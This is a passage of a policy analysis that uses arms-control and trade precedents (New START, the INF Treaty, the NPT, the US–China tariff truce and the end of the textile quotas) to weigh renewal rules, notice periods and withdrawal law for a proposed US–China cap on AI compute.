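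Reports conflict on whether the US Navy has begun putting more missiles on some submarines since New START expired. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) says this began within days of expiry. TRT World's *US considers expanding nuclear arsenal, resuming underground testing* also draws on New York Times reporting, but describes reopening the submarines' missile tubes as only a possible step. TRT World's version is more likely, because Congress had provided $62 million for this work to begin after 1 March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists expected it to take at least several months.

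Russia says it is keeping to the limits, but outsiders have little evidence beyond its word and satellite imagery. The US and Russia did agree on 5 February to restore high-level military communications, which they had suspended in late 2021.

Restraint after expiry is easier with warheads than it would be with chips. A country that can already destroy its rival gains little from deploying more warheads, and they earn no money. AI chips can earn money as soon as a company installs them, so companies would want to order more on the day a cap ended, even if neither government wanted a race. A promise like Lavrov's would therefore have to restrain businesses as well as the military.

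### A bridge or a better treaty

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, thinks Washington should have accepted a one-year extension. In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026), she accepts that the United States must respond to China's growing nuclear arsenal and may need to deploy more warheads, but argues that it could have spent the year planning for this while Russia stayed within the treaty's limits. Without those limits, she warned senators, Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads. She also agrees with the administration that a new treaty should cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and the unusual new systems it has built since 2011.

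The administration argues that the old limits no longer suited American needs. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and said that a future agreement must deal with China's rapidly growing arsenal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023 and that a treaty needs at least two parties. Mark Schneider, who quotes Rubio in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (2026), thinks Trump made the right decision.

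Rubio is right that the United States could no longer check Russian numbers properly. But his department's reports suggest that Russia mostly respected the limits, so they restrained both countries. The concern about China is a good reason to want a different treaty eventually. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the old limits in 2026, when most ways of adding warheads would have taken many months anyway.

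Events since then have favoured Gottemoeller. China said on 6 February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's public remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which the administration could call progress. But Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons.

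Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed, writing in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five long-recognised nuclear powers have had a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In December 2026 there were still no negotiations with Russia or China, and the year that Putin offered had two months left.

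A compute cap would eventually meet the same objection. After five years, another country might be important in AI, or companies might be using a kind of chip the negotiators had not anticipated. Some officials would then want to let the cap lapse and negotiate a better one. Gottemoeller's answer applies there too, because the parties can keep the old limit while they work on a new one. But the country that needs more time to prepare would gain more from a temporary extension, and in early 2032 that would probably be China.

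### Nothing ready to replace it

A gap between treaties does less harm when both sides expect a new one soon. New START's predecessor, START I, also expired without an immediate replacement, and its inspections ended with it in December 2009. But negotiators were already working on New START, and the two presidents signed it four months later.

When New START expired in 2026, there was no draft of a successor treaty. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States had also cut funding for the offices that would have to negotiate and carry out a new agreement. A compute cap agreement could require the parties to start talks on a successor two years before expiry. The talks might fail, but the parties would at least have staff and draft texts when a president became interested.

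Renewal dates also give governments a chance to raise other disputes, so having fewer of them would limit those chances. Russia said in 2023 that it would resume participating in New START only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. China broke off nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan, so disputes over the island would be hard to keep out of talks about renewing a compute cap.

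### If the cap ends unless both governments agree

New START ended without either government having to reject its limits. Trump only had to leave Putin's offer unanswered, because the treaty would expire unless both governments made a new arrangement. A compute cap with the same rule would give the bargaining advantage to the government that would lose less from expiry.

Suppose a second five-year term is worth 10 units more than expiry to Beijing but only 2 more to Washington, because American factories could build faster if the cap ended. Washington can refuse to sign until Beijing offers something, such as wider inspections. If they split the total gain of 12 evenly, each ends up with 6, and Beijing has conceded 4. At a later renewal, the bargaining advantage could pass to Beijing if Chinese factories had caught up.

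The United States used this kind of advantage in its science and technology agreement with China. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement in 1979, and later governments usually renewed it for five years at a time. By August 2023 some members of Congress wanted to drop it, and the Biden administration agreed to extend it for only six months, and then for six more. It lapsed in August 2024. That December the two governments renewed it for five years and backdated the renewal to August. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. China had been keen to renew, and the short extensions gave American negotiators time to narrow the agreement.

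The lapse did little damage, since scientists could wait a few months and diplomats could backdate the paperwork. But backdating a compute cap would not undo what companies had done in the meantime. If they installed a million chips during a four-month gap, the other side would have to bargain to get them switched off.

The tariff truce between the two countries has had even shorter terms. It began in May 2025 with 90 days, and the governments added another 90 in August. In October Trump and Xi agreed on a year. In September 2026 Bessent announced a two-month extension, to 10 January 2027. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Washington had at first considered three to six months and Beijing had wanted longer.

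According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said he was exploring a bigger deal with He Lifeng. Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to the Chinese foreign ministry, said Beijing could accept a two-month extension because the United States would still depend on Chinese rare earths when it ended. A short extension suits a government that expects to keep its bargaining power, and Wu was confident that China would.

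China carried out the extension on 9 November, one day before the old truce ran out. It kept its 24% additional tariff on American goods suspended and left a 10% tariff in place. It also extended its waivers of export controls on certain minerals. But it reserved the right to adjust its tariffs if Washington used another trade law to replace the US tariffs that American courts had ruled invalid, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

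A week later Washington brought in its tighter rules on remote access to AI chips. The new US–China Board of Trade, which is supposed to work out tariff cuts, had held its first meeting on 13 November without announcing results. The Shenzhen summit on 19 November changed no tariffs either, according to *US-China nach dem APEC-Gipfel* (2026). Trump's party had also lost both houses of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks this leaves him less room to keep his promises.

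The truce has survived every deadline so far, so frequent renewal does not have to end in collapse. It has survived partly because both sides could reverse a lapse. If the 24% tariff returns in January, Beijing can suspend it again the next day. Two months would be far too short for a compute cap, because companies would keep preparing for expiry and the governments would always be near the end of a term, when cheating is most tempting.

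### If the cap continues unless one objects

Automatic renewal moves the advantage to the government that likes the cap as it is. In the example, Washington would lose 2 units by objecting, so Beijing has little reason to believe a threat to object, and the cap continues without any concession from Beijing.

If Washington would instead gain 3 units from expiry, it could credibly threaten to object, and Beijing would have to offer at least 3 units to keep the cap, whichever renewal rule applied. Automatic renewal therefore protects a cap when a government is distracted or bluffing, but not when it really wants to leave.

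It is hard to know whether Trump would have objected to an automatic renewal in 2026. He liked Putin's offer at first but did not act on it for more than four months, which looks like indifference. But he also called New START badly negotiated and complained that Russia was grossly violating it, so he might have objected if that had been the only way to end the limits. To do so, he would have had to announce a decision and defend it. Democrats in both houses had introduced resolutions urging him to negotiate with Russia and not to deploy more warheads, and they would have had a clear decision to oppose. Automatic renewal would have made the limits more likely to survive, though perhaps still not likely.

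The 1972 American–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea is a precedent for automatic renewal. It renews every three years, and either side can end it with six months' notice. It outlasted the Soviet Union. However, it mainly requires navies to signal clearly and keep a safe distance, which is a small burden. A compute cap would hold back some of the most valuable companies in both countries, so objections would be much more likely.

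The rule also makes the first negotiation harder, because a government has to bargain over a cap that renews itself as if it were nearly permanent.

The deadline for objecting to renewal matters as much as the default. If a government must object a year before the term ends, the objection works much like a withdrawal notice.

### A conference that cannot choose expiry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had a cleverer renewal rule. When its 25-year term ended, its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

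When the members met in New York in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Many other members preferred fixed periods, because each new decision would let them ask again what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. More than half the members eventually sponsored indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote. In return, the members without nuclear weapons got a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and a stronger system of reviews every five years. Arab states also got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

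The members without nuclear weapons lost most of their bargaining power once they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Kimball says the major nuclear powers have failed to make progress on disarmament for more than 15 years. The other members can complain at the review conferences, but they can no longer threaten to limit how long the NPT lasts.

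Majority voting would be no use to two countries, but they could still rule out immediate expiry. For example, a compute cap might require them to choose between extending it for two years or ten, with two years as the default if they disagreed. The government that wanted the shorter extension would have the advantage, because it could get its way by refusing to agree. But to end the cap, it would have to withdraw openly rather than let the deadline pass.

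This would be a good rule for two governments that both want a lasting cap but disagree about how long to commit. A government unsure whether it wanted a cap at all would probably notice that the two-year extensions could continue indefinitely.

### Conditions in place of a date

The parties could also agree that the cap continues until AI systems or safety research meet certain conditions. Finke would give the parties five years to write those conditions. Which side has the advantage would then depend on who judges whether the conditions have been met.

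If both governments must agree that a test has been passed, the one that benefits from the cap can keep finding fault with the results. Washington might do this if the cap protected an American lead, and Beijing might if it needed more time to build factories. If an independent panel decides, the government whose companies are closest to passing has the advantage, since it can pay for the remaining work and could also pressure the panel.

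Governments should at least settle the conditions for renewal well before the deadline. Trump set conditions for extending New START only in the last months before its 2021 deadline. Russia refused them, and three months later Biden extended the treaty without them. A government that expects a more accommodating president will usually prefer to wait.

Even measurable conditions leave room for argument. As part of the tariff truce, China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans and $17 billion of other farm goods. Bessent said in September that China was on track with the soybeans but behind on the rest, and then extended the truce anyway. Officials could measure the purchases, but they still had to decide whether a shortfall was serious enough to end the deal. They would find it much harder to agree on whether an AI system was safe.

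## What does the end of the INF Treaty show about withdrawal and notice?

New START ended because its only extension ran out. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, had no expiry date and never needed renewal. But Article XV let either side leave on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019.

A compute cap without an end date would have the same weakness if it had the same withdrawal clause. The INF Treaty gave even less protection than six months' notice, because the United States and Russia both suspended their participation on the day the notice period began.

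### A permanent ban with temporary inspections

The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. Under the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, each country could inspect the other's missile bases and related sites up to 20 times a year for three years, then 15 times a year for five years and 10 times a year for another five. The treaty took effect in June 1988, so these inspections ended in 2001, but the ban continued.

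American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for members of Congress, includes an account by Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, of how Russia tested it. Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed such a test if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a distance under 500 kilometres. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia was able to develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

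Longer inspections might not have prevented this. Inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty covered, and they permanently monitored just one factory in each country. American intelligence found the missile without their help. Still, for the ban's last 18 years each side had to rely entirely on its own intelligence, and a hidden cluster of chips would be harder to find that way than a missile in flight. A compute cap with no end date would therefore need inspections that continue for as long as the cap does.

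Russia could have left the treaty lawfully. In March 2005, Jeffrey Lewis of the blog Arms Control Wonk wrote that Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal, according to the blog's *How the INF Treaty died*. But leaving openly would have freed the United States to build the same missiles. By cheating, Russia could have its missile while the Americans remained bound. An easy exit therefore doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, because a cheater also benefits from the other side's restraint.

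### Eleven years from suspicion to exit

The United States noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation. When the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said it could not fly as far as the treaty's limit and had covered less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, according to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo.

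In December 2017 the first Trump administration announced research on a new American missile, which the INF Treaty allowed as long as the missile wasn't flight-tested. Trump said on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

At a final meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that its range was legal. In return, it wanted proof that American launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The Americans replied that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flew and that Russia would have to destroy it. On 2 February the United States gave notice and suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August.

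On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher was a version of the Mk 41, the type Russia had complained about in Romania, although the Pentagon said the two systems were different. The test came 16 days after the treaty ended, so the United States had almost certainly begun preparing for it while the treaty was in force.

The slowest part of the American response was deciding what to do. The response window in Gan's model lasts at most 12 months, so a government that took even one year to decide how to answer a violation of a compute cap would use up the whole window. But Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the Russian missile did not bring a significant military advantage, so Washington had little reason to hurry. It would probably act faster if it thought a rival was months away from a decisive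 lead in AI.

The suspensions are more worrying for anyone relying on a notice clause. Pompeo argued that Russia's violation entitled the United States to stop performing its own obligations, whatever the notice period. The United States had warned Russia 60 days earlier, and Trump had announced the exit in October, so in practice Russia had more than nine months to prepare. A party to a compute cap could make the same argument with much less warning, and its rival would have to decide immediately whether the alleged violation was real.

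### What the two countries did with their freedom

The United States first sent a launcher for missiles the treaty had banned abroad in April 2024, when the Typhon arrived in the Philippines, nearly five years after the treaty ended. It had tested a missile within days of the treaty's end, but took years to produce a complete system and find a country willing to host it. Chips would be quicker to put to use, because companies could install them in data centres they already had.

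Russia responded to the American exit with a moratorium. Its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, described this as a promise not to deploy missiles banned by the treaty until American ones appeared in Europe, according to Mail.ru's *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет в ФРГ*. The moratorium did not restrain Russia much. Ukrainian officials say Russia fired the 9M729 at their country twice in 2022. In November 2024, Russia attacked Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that the treaty would have banned.

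Lebanon24's *موسكو: الغرب رفض ضبط التسلح* reports that on 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced Moscow would abandon its commitments under the treaty. Ukraine counted 23 launches of the 9M729 missile between August and October. By then the United States was planning to place long-range missiles in Germany in 2026. Grushko said in February that Moscow was willing to discuss that plan. Russia has also put the Oreshnik missile in Belarus.

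Ukrainian prosecutors say that a 9M729 fired on 5 October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres and killed five people near Lviv. Two experts who examined photographs of debris concluded that it probably came from the missile, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Reuters, which obtained the photographs, could not verify their location or date. Even so, Russia's claim that the missile's range is under 500 kilometres is now very hard to believe, and the American accusation was almost certainly right. Public evidence of this kind took eleven years to appear. A government that had to convince its own voters or allies of a violation before leaving a compute cap might have to wait far too long.

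### Did China drive the American decision?

The treaty bound only the United States and the states that succeeded the Soviet Union, so China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. Admiral Harry Harris, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. When Trump announced the American exit, he cited Russia's violation and China's absence, and said the United States would have to develop such weapons too.

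Most of the official record is about Russia. The State Department accused Russia of violations in five annual reports, and in its 2017 strategy the administration promised to stop new US missile research if Russia complied. Two months before Trump's announcement, the National Institute for Public Policy (2018), an American think tank, urged the United States to give notice because of continuing Russian violations. Pompeo did not demand in his ultimatum that China join the treaty. If China had been the main reason for withdrawal, Russian compliance would not have solved the problem.

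Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty before Pompeo offered Russia a last chance to comply, so the offer may not have been entirely sincere. The United States also sent its first Typhon missile launcher to Asia, not Europe. Russia's violation probably explains how Washington could justify leaving, and China helps explain why it made so little effort to stay. Nobody can separate the two motives with confidence, because Russia never complied, so Washington never had to decide whether to leave because of China alone.

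The INF Treaty left out China, an important rival. A US–China compute cap would include the two leading AI powers, so it would not start with a comparable gap, but one could emerge over a twenty-year term. Either government might also cite a third country as its reason for leaving when its real concern was the other party.

### How much notice earlier agreements required

The notice period should be long enough for the remaining party to detect what the other has prepared, decide how to respond and restart its own build-up. A formal announcement makes detection easier, because the remaining party at least knows that the other is leaving. But the departing party may not disclose how many buildings it has finished or chips it has ordered.

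| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
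| Outer Space Treaty | 12 months | No reason needed |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Could not end before the last day of 1936 |

Finke writes in his survey of treaties that the NPT requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but Article X of the NPT requires three. He also says that Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty after 24 years, but Japan did so in December 1934, less than 13 years after the signing. The treaty ended for all its members two years later.

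The nuclear treaties have some of the shortest notice periods, although they deal with the most dangerous weapons. This makes some sense for the United States and Russia, because neither could disarm the other by building more missiles for six months, so neither needed much time to respond. A country that feared its rival could gain a decisive lead in AI would need longer notice.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied withdrawal clauses in 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. It found that agreements tend to require longer notice when the incentives to cheat are stronger, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). A compute cap would give both countries strong reasons to cheat, so by this pattern it should require long notice.

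Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, though few had them. Long notice protects each member from a sudden exit by the others, which may matter more to a government than its own freedom to leave. However, all these agreements have at least three parties, and most require much less of their members than a compute cap would. Governments also preferred the kinds of exit clause they had signed before. American and Chinese negotiators might therefore copy a three- or six-month notice period from an arms control treaty out of habit, even if it made little sense for data centres.

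*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a country that expects to grow stronger will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or a sunset. China might be such a country if it expects its chipmakers to catch up. In the first years of a cap, though, it would need protection from an American exit, because American companies could build much faster. Beijing might therefore want a long notice period at the start and a short one later, while Washington might want the reverse.

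### The case for four months

Finke bases his four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. In his scenario, a state far behind in AI acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them, and the members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four. Finke chooses the shorter figure and notes that it falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements, so most of them require longer notice.

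The percentile shows only that four months' notice would not be unusual, since those agreements cover many subjects where a few months matter little. The construction time is a better guide, but even in Finke's scenario four months may be too long. If the outsider builds in four months, and a member takes two months to detect this and decide to withdraw, then four months' notice would leave the member free to respond only in month six, two months after the outsider finished. If the outsider needs 12 months, the member could accept almost ten months' notice. Finke accepts that good monitoring of outsiders could change his answer, and that construction may become faster.

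Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, which is close to the present situation for a cap between the United States and China. Even if such an outsider appeared, both governments would want to stay ahead of it, so they could agree within days to raise the limit. Finke's scenario therefore gives little reason to make it easy for either country to withdraw from a two-country cap on its own.

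Finke's four months would mainly protect the country that wants to leave, and they are a poor guide to how much time the other country would need.

### The case for twelve

Scher and colleagues set a year's notice for a different reason: to give a departing country time to surrender its chips and chipmaking machines, as their draft requires, and inspectors time to certify the result. They also fear that one country's exit would persuade others to follow and restart the race. They cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for a year's notice, but found no precedent for what the departing country would have to do during that year.

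They admit that enforcing this would be difficult, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If the parties wanted more protection, American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from abroad to keep working, as in Plan A. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if a party left.

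Any of these would make the exact notice period much less important, because the remaining party could stop the withdrawing party's machines. They would also give each government a way to hurt the other during an unrelated dispute. Beijing already objects to depending on American chips, and it is unlikely to welcome a switch in its own data centres that the United States controls.

A harsh exit clause may also discourage governments from using it. A country that must surrender its chips after giving notice would do better to cheat secretly, as Russia did, or to accuse its rival of a violation and suspend the agreement. The year of notice would protect the other side only if the departing country chose to give notice.

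### A country that prepares before giving notice

Suppose a country secretly decides to leave a cap on chip stocks. Before giving notice, it finishes the buildings, connects the power and arranges to receive chips on the day its obligations end. The other country has prepared nothing. It takes two months to decide on a response and then has to build its own data centres, which it may start doing during the notice period. If building takes 12 months, the second country will be ready 14 months after the notice. With a four-month notice period, the country that leaves has a ten-month head start.

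| Notice | Head start if the rival builds in 4 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 10 months | 22 months |
| 6 months | None | 8 months | 20 months |
| 12 months | None | 2 months | 14 months |
| 24 months | None | None | 2 months |

Finke's four months' notice would be nearly enough if the remaining country could match the fastest construction on record. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American data centre usually takes about 24 months to build. At that speed, even MIRI's twelve months' notice would give the withdrawing country a head start of more than a year. The table also assumes that both countries can get the chips they want, an assumption that would be too favourable to China in the early years of a cap.

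No notice period used for nuclear weapons passes this test unless construction is very fast. The Washington treaty's two-year period comes closest. But under a very long notice period, a government that sincerely believed the cap had become dangerous would have to respect it for two more years, and might break it instead.

Early detection can substitute for notice. If inspectors report the new buildings eight months before a country announces its exit, and the other country responds at once, four months' notice protects the other country as well as twelve would have without that warning. The other country could also keep its own empty buildings ready, which would protect it without inspectors but leave both sides better prepared for a race.

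Notice matters less under a limit on training runs. Both countries would already have their data centres and could start large runs as soon as the limit ended, so the country that hadn't withdrawn would mainly need time to decide how to respond. Three or four months might be enough, though the country with more chips would still have the advantage.

A long enough notice period may also let voters or a new leader reverse an exit before it does much damage, as happened with the United States' first exit from the Paris Agreement. Trump announced the exit on 1 June 2017, but the agreement did not allow anyone to leave in its first three years and required 12 months' notice after that (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Biden brought the country back in a few months later. Long notice would help a compute cap in this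 way only if the leaver kept to the limit during the notice period.

An agreement can also keep some duties in force after a country leaves. Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member's exit. A compute cap could similarly let inspectors stay for several years after the limit on chips ended. A government determined to leave might expel them anyway, but that would at least be a clear warning.

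### What international law would allow

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. The US and China could therefore end a cap by mutual consent, whatever its term. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that nobody may leave, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. If negotiators left the clause out to make the commitment firmer, a government that wanted to leave would probably argue that a right to do so was implied, and the two sides would be disputing the treaty's meaning just as one of them was trying to withdraw.

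Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party end or suspend a treaty after a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Exceeding the cap on chips would surely qualify. Delaying an inspector for two days probably would not, but a government looking for a way out could claim that it did. Article 65 normally gives the accused party at least three months to object before the other acts. There is an exception for cases of special urgency, which a government would certainly invoke if it believed a breakout was under way.

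Under Article 62, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks a country outside the agreement might bring about such a change by approaching more advanced AI than the members have. That is possible, but the parties could hardly claim that they had not foreseen faster chips or better algorithms. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's similar argument that political change and new environmental knowledge had released it from a treaty to build dams on the Danube.

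Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, and that it must act in good faith and give reasonable notice. These rules would be some help in a dispute over money, but they would do little for a government whose rival had already gained a decisive lead in AI.

A government that leaves under a "supreme interests" clause decides for itself whether its reasons qualify, but the INF Treaty required it to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. When George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, he publicly cited the threat from terrorists and rogue states, although Russia was the only other party. The duty to give reasons can still help the other side if it reveals a complaint that the two governments could settle before the notice period ends.

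North Korea relied on an earlier, suspended notice to give only one day's warning that it was leaving the NPT. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the announcement in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it said that it would leave the next day because it had only one day of notice left to serve. Many members have never accepted this exit, and the United States still considers North Korea bound by the treaty and in violation of it. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after a nuclear test in 2006, regardless of the dispute.

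A compute cap could easily state that a cancelled notice has no further effect and that any new notice starts the full period again. Without that rule, a government could let almost the whole notice period run, return to the agreement, and then withdraw years later with only a day's notice.

### How an American president could leave

The US Constitution requires a president to get two-thirds of the Senate's support to make a treaty, but it doesn't say who may end one. In practice, presidents end treaties themselves. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan on a year's notice when he recognised the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty without a Senate vote.

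Congress has tried to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. In late 2018 several Democratic senators introduced a bill to block money for a new INF-range missile until the administration had, among other things, identified an ally willing to host it. The bill did not stop the US from leaving the INF Treaty. A 2019 law required the president to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over its members' territory. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and his lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could attach a similar rule to a compute cap, but China could not be sure that a court would enforce it.

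Instead of a treaty, a president can make an executive agreement, which doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way. He treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, which has even less legal force, and Trump left it in 2018 by announcing his withdrawal. A compute cap made as a political commitment would have no enforceable notice period.

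A president can leave a treaty about as easily as an executive agreement, but a successor can rejoin an executive agreement much more easily. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025. Rejoining a treaty would probably require the votes of 67 senators. Beijing might still prefer a treaty, because approving one would almost certainly take votes from both parties, and a cap with support from both would be more likely to survive a change of president.

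Both houses of Congress could also approve an executive agreement by simple majorities, as they did with the 1972 interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missile launchers. The agreement might need that approval, because American law forbids the executive branch to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, though it is unsettled whether AI chips are armaments.

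Congress would have the most control over an exit if it put the cap into domestic law. A president who left the agreement could not repeal the statute, so American companies would have to obey its limits until Congress changed them or the statute's own terms released the companies. That would reassure Beijing, but American negotiators would want a similar constraint on Chinese companies, and it would be hard to find one. The Standing Committee of China's legislature formally decides whether to end important treaties, but it is very unlikely to resist Xi.

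## What happened when other limits ended and one side could build fast?

A long notice period is most useful when a rival is ready to build on the day its obligations end. One side was ready in this way when earlier limits on Chinese clothing, Japanese battleships, Soviet nuclear tests and Iranian uranium ended or broke down. In each case the other side had some way to respond, but its response was usually late or too small.

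### Chinese clothing in 2005

From 1974, rich countries used quotas to limit the clothing and textiles they bought from poorer ones. In 1994 they agreed to remove the quotas in four steps over ten years. A stepped schedule like this is called a glide path, and this one left most of the drop until the end. Each importing country chose which goods to free first, as long as every step covered a set share of its 1990 imports. The United States began with products such as tents and life jackets, which had no American quotas to remove (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010, *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA)*). The last step, on 1 January 2005, covered 49% of the trade.

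Chinese manufacturers knew ten years ahead when the textile quotas would end. They had built spare capacity to switch on as soon as that happened, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Geopolitical Challenge of Chinese Textile Exports*. Economists knew that exports might surge but could not say by how much. One model's predictions for growth in Chinese exports ranged from 8% to 104%.

China's textile and clothing exports to the United States rose 39% by volume in 2005. Exports of the goods whose quotas ended that January rose 270%, and among those goods, prices fell 41% where China had been filling its quotas. Most other countries sold less to the United States than in 2004. In January, China sent nearly 27 million pairs of cotton trousers, up from 1.9 million a year earlier, according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. The January figure comes from Chinese customs,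 but American data also show imports averaging about 28 million pairs a month from January to April. The quota for all of 2004 had been 29 million pairs.

| Millions of dozens | American quota, 2004 | Imports from China, 2005 | New limit, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton knit shirts | 2.5 | 20.6 | 20.8 |
| Cotton trousers | 2.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 |
| Sweaters | 1.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Underwear | 5.3 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

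### A safeguard that started late

Importing countries set the new limits in the last column under a special safeguard that China accepted when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Until the end of 2008, any member whose market was harmed by a surge in Chinese textile imports could limit those imports to 7.5% above the previous year's quantity, or 6% above for wool. Each limit lasted at most a year unless the importing country repeated the procedure.

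That procedure was slow. Jones (2006), in *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China*, a report for the US Congress, describes 15 working days to check a petition, usually 30 days for public comment and about 60 more for a decision. American manufacturers tried to save time by filing petitions in late 2004 that cited the threat of a surge. Importers sued, and two days before the quotas ended a court barred the government from considering such petitions. An appeals court suspended that order in April 2005. By the end of that month, China had shipped almost four times its 2004 quota of cotton trousers. The first new limits took effect on 23 May.

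The delay also made the limits much looser, because the formula started from recent imports. If the United States had applied the 7.5% rule to the old quota on the first day, China could have sent 2.6 million dozen pairs of trousers in 2005. The limit the two governments negotiated for 2006 was more than seven times that. The safeguard slowed further growth, but China kept nearly everything it had gained in the surge.

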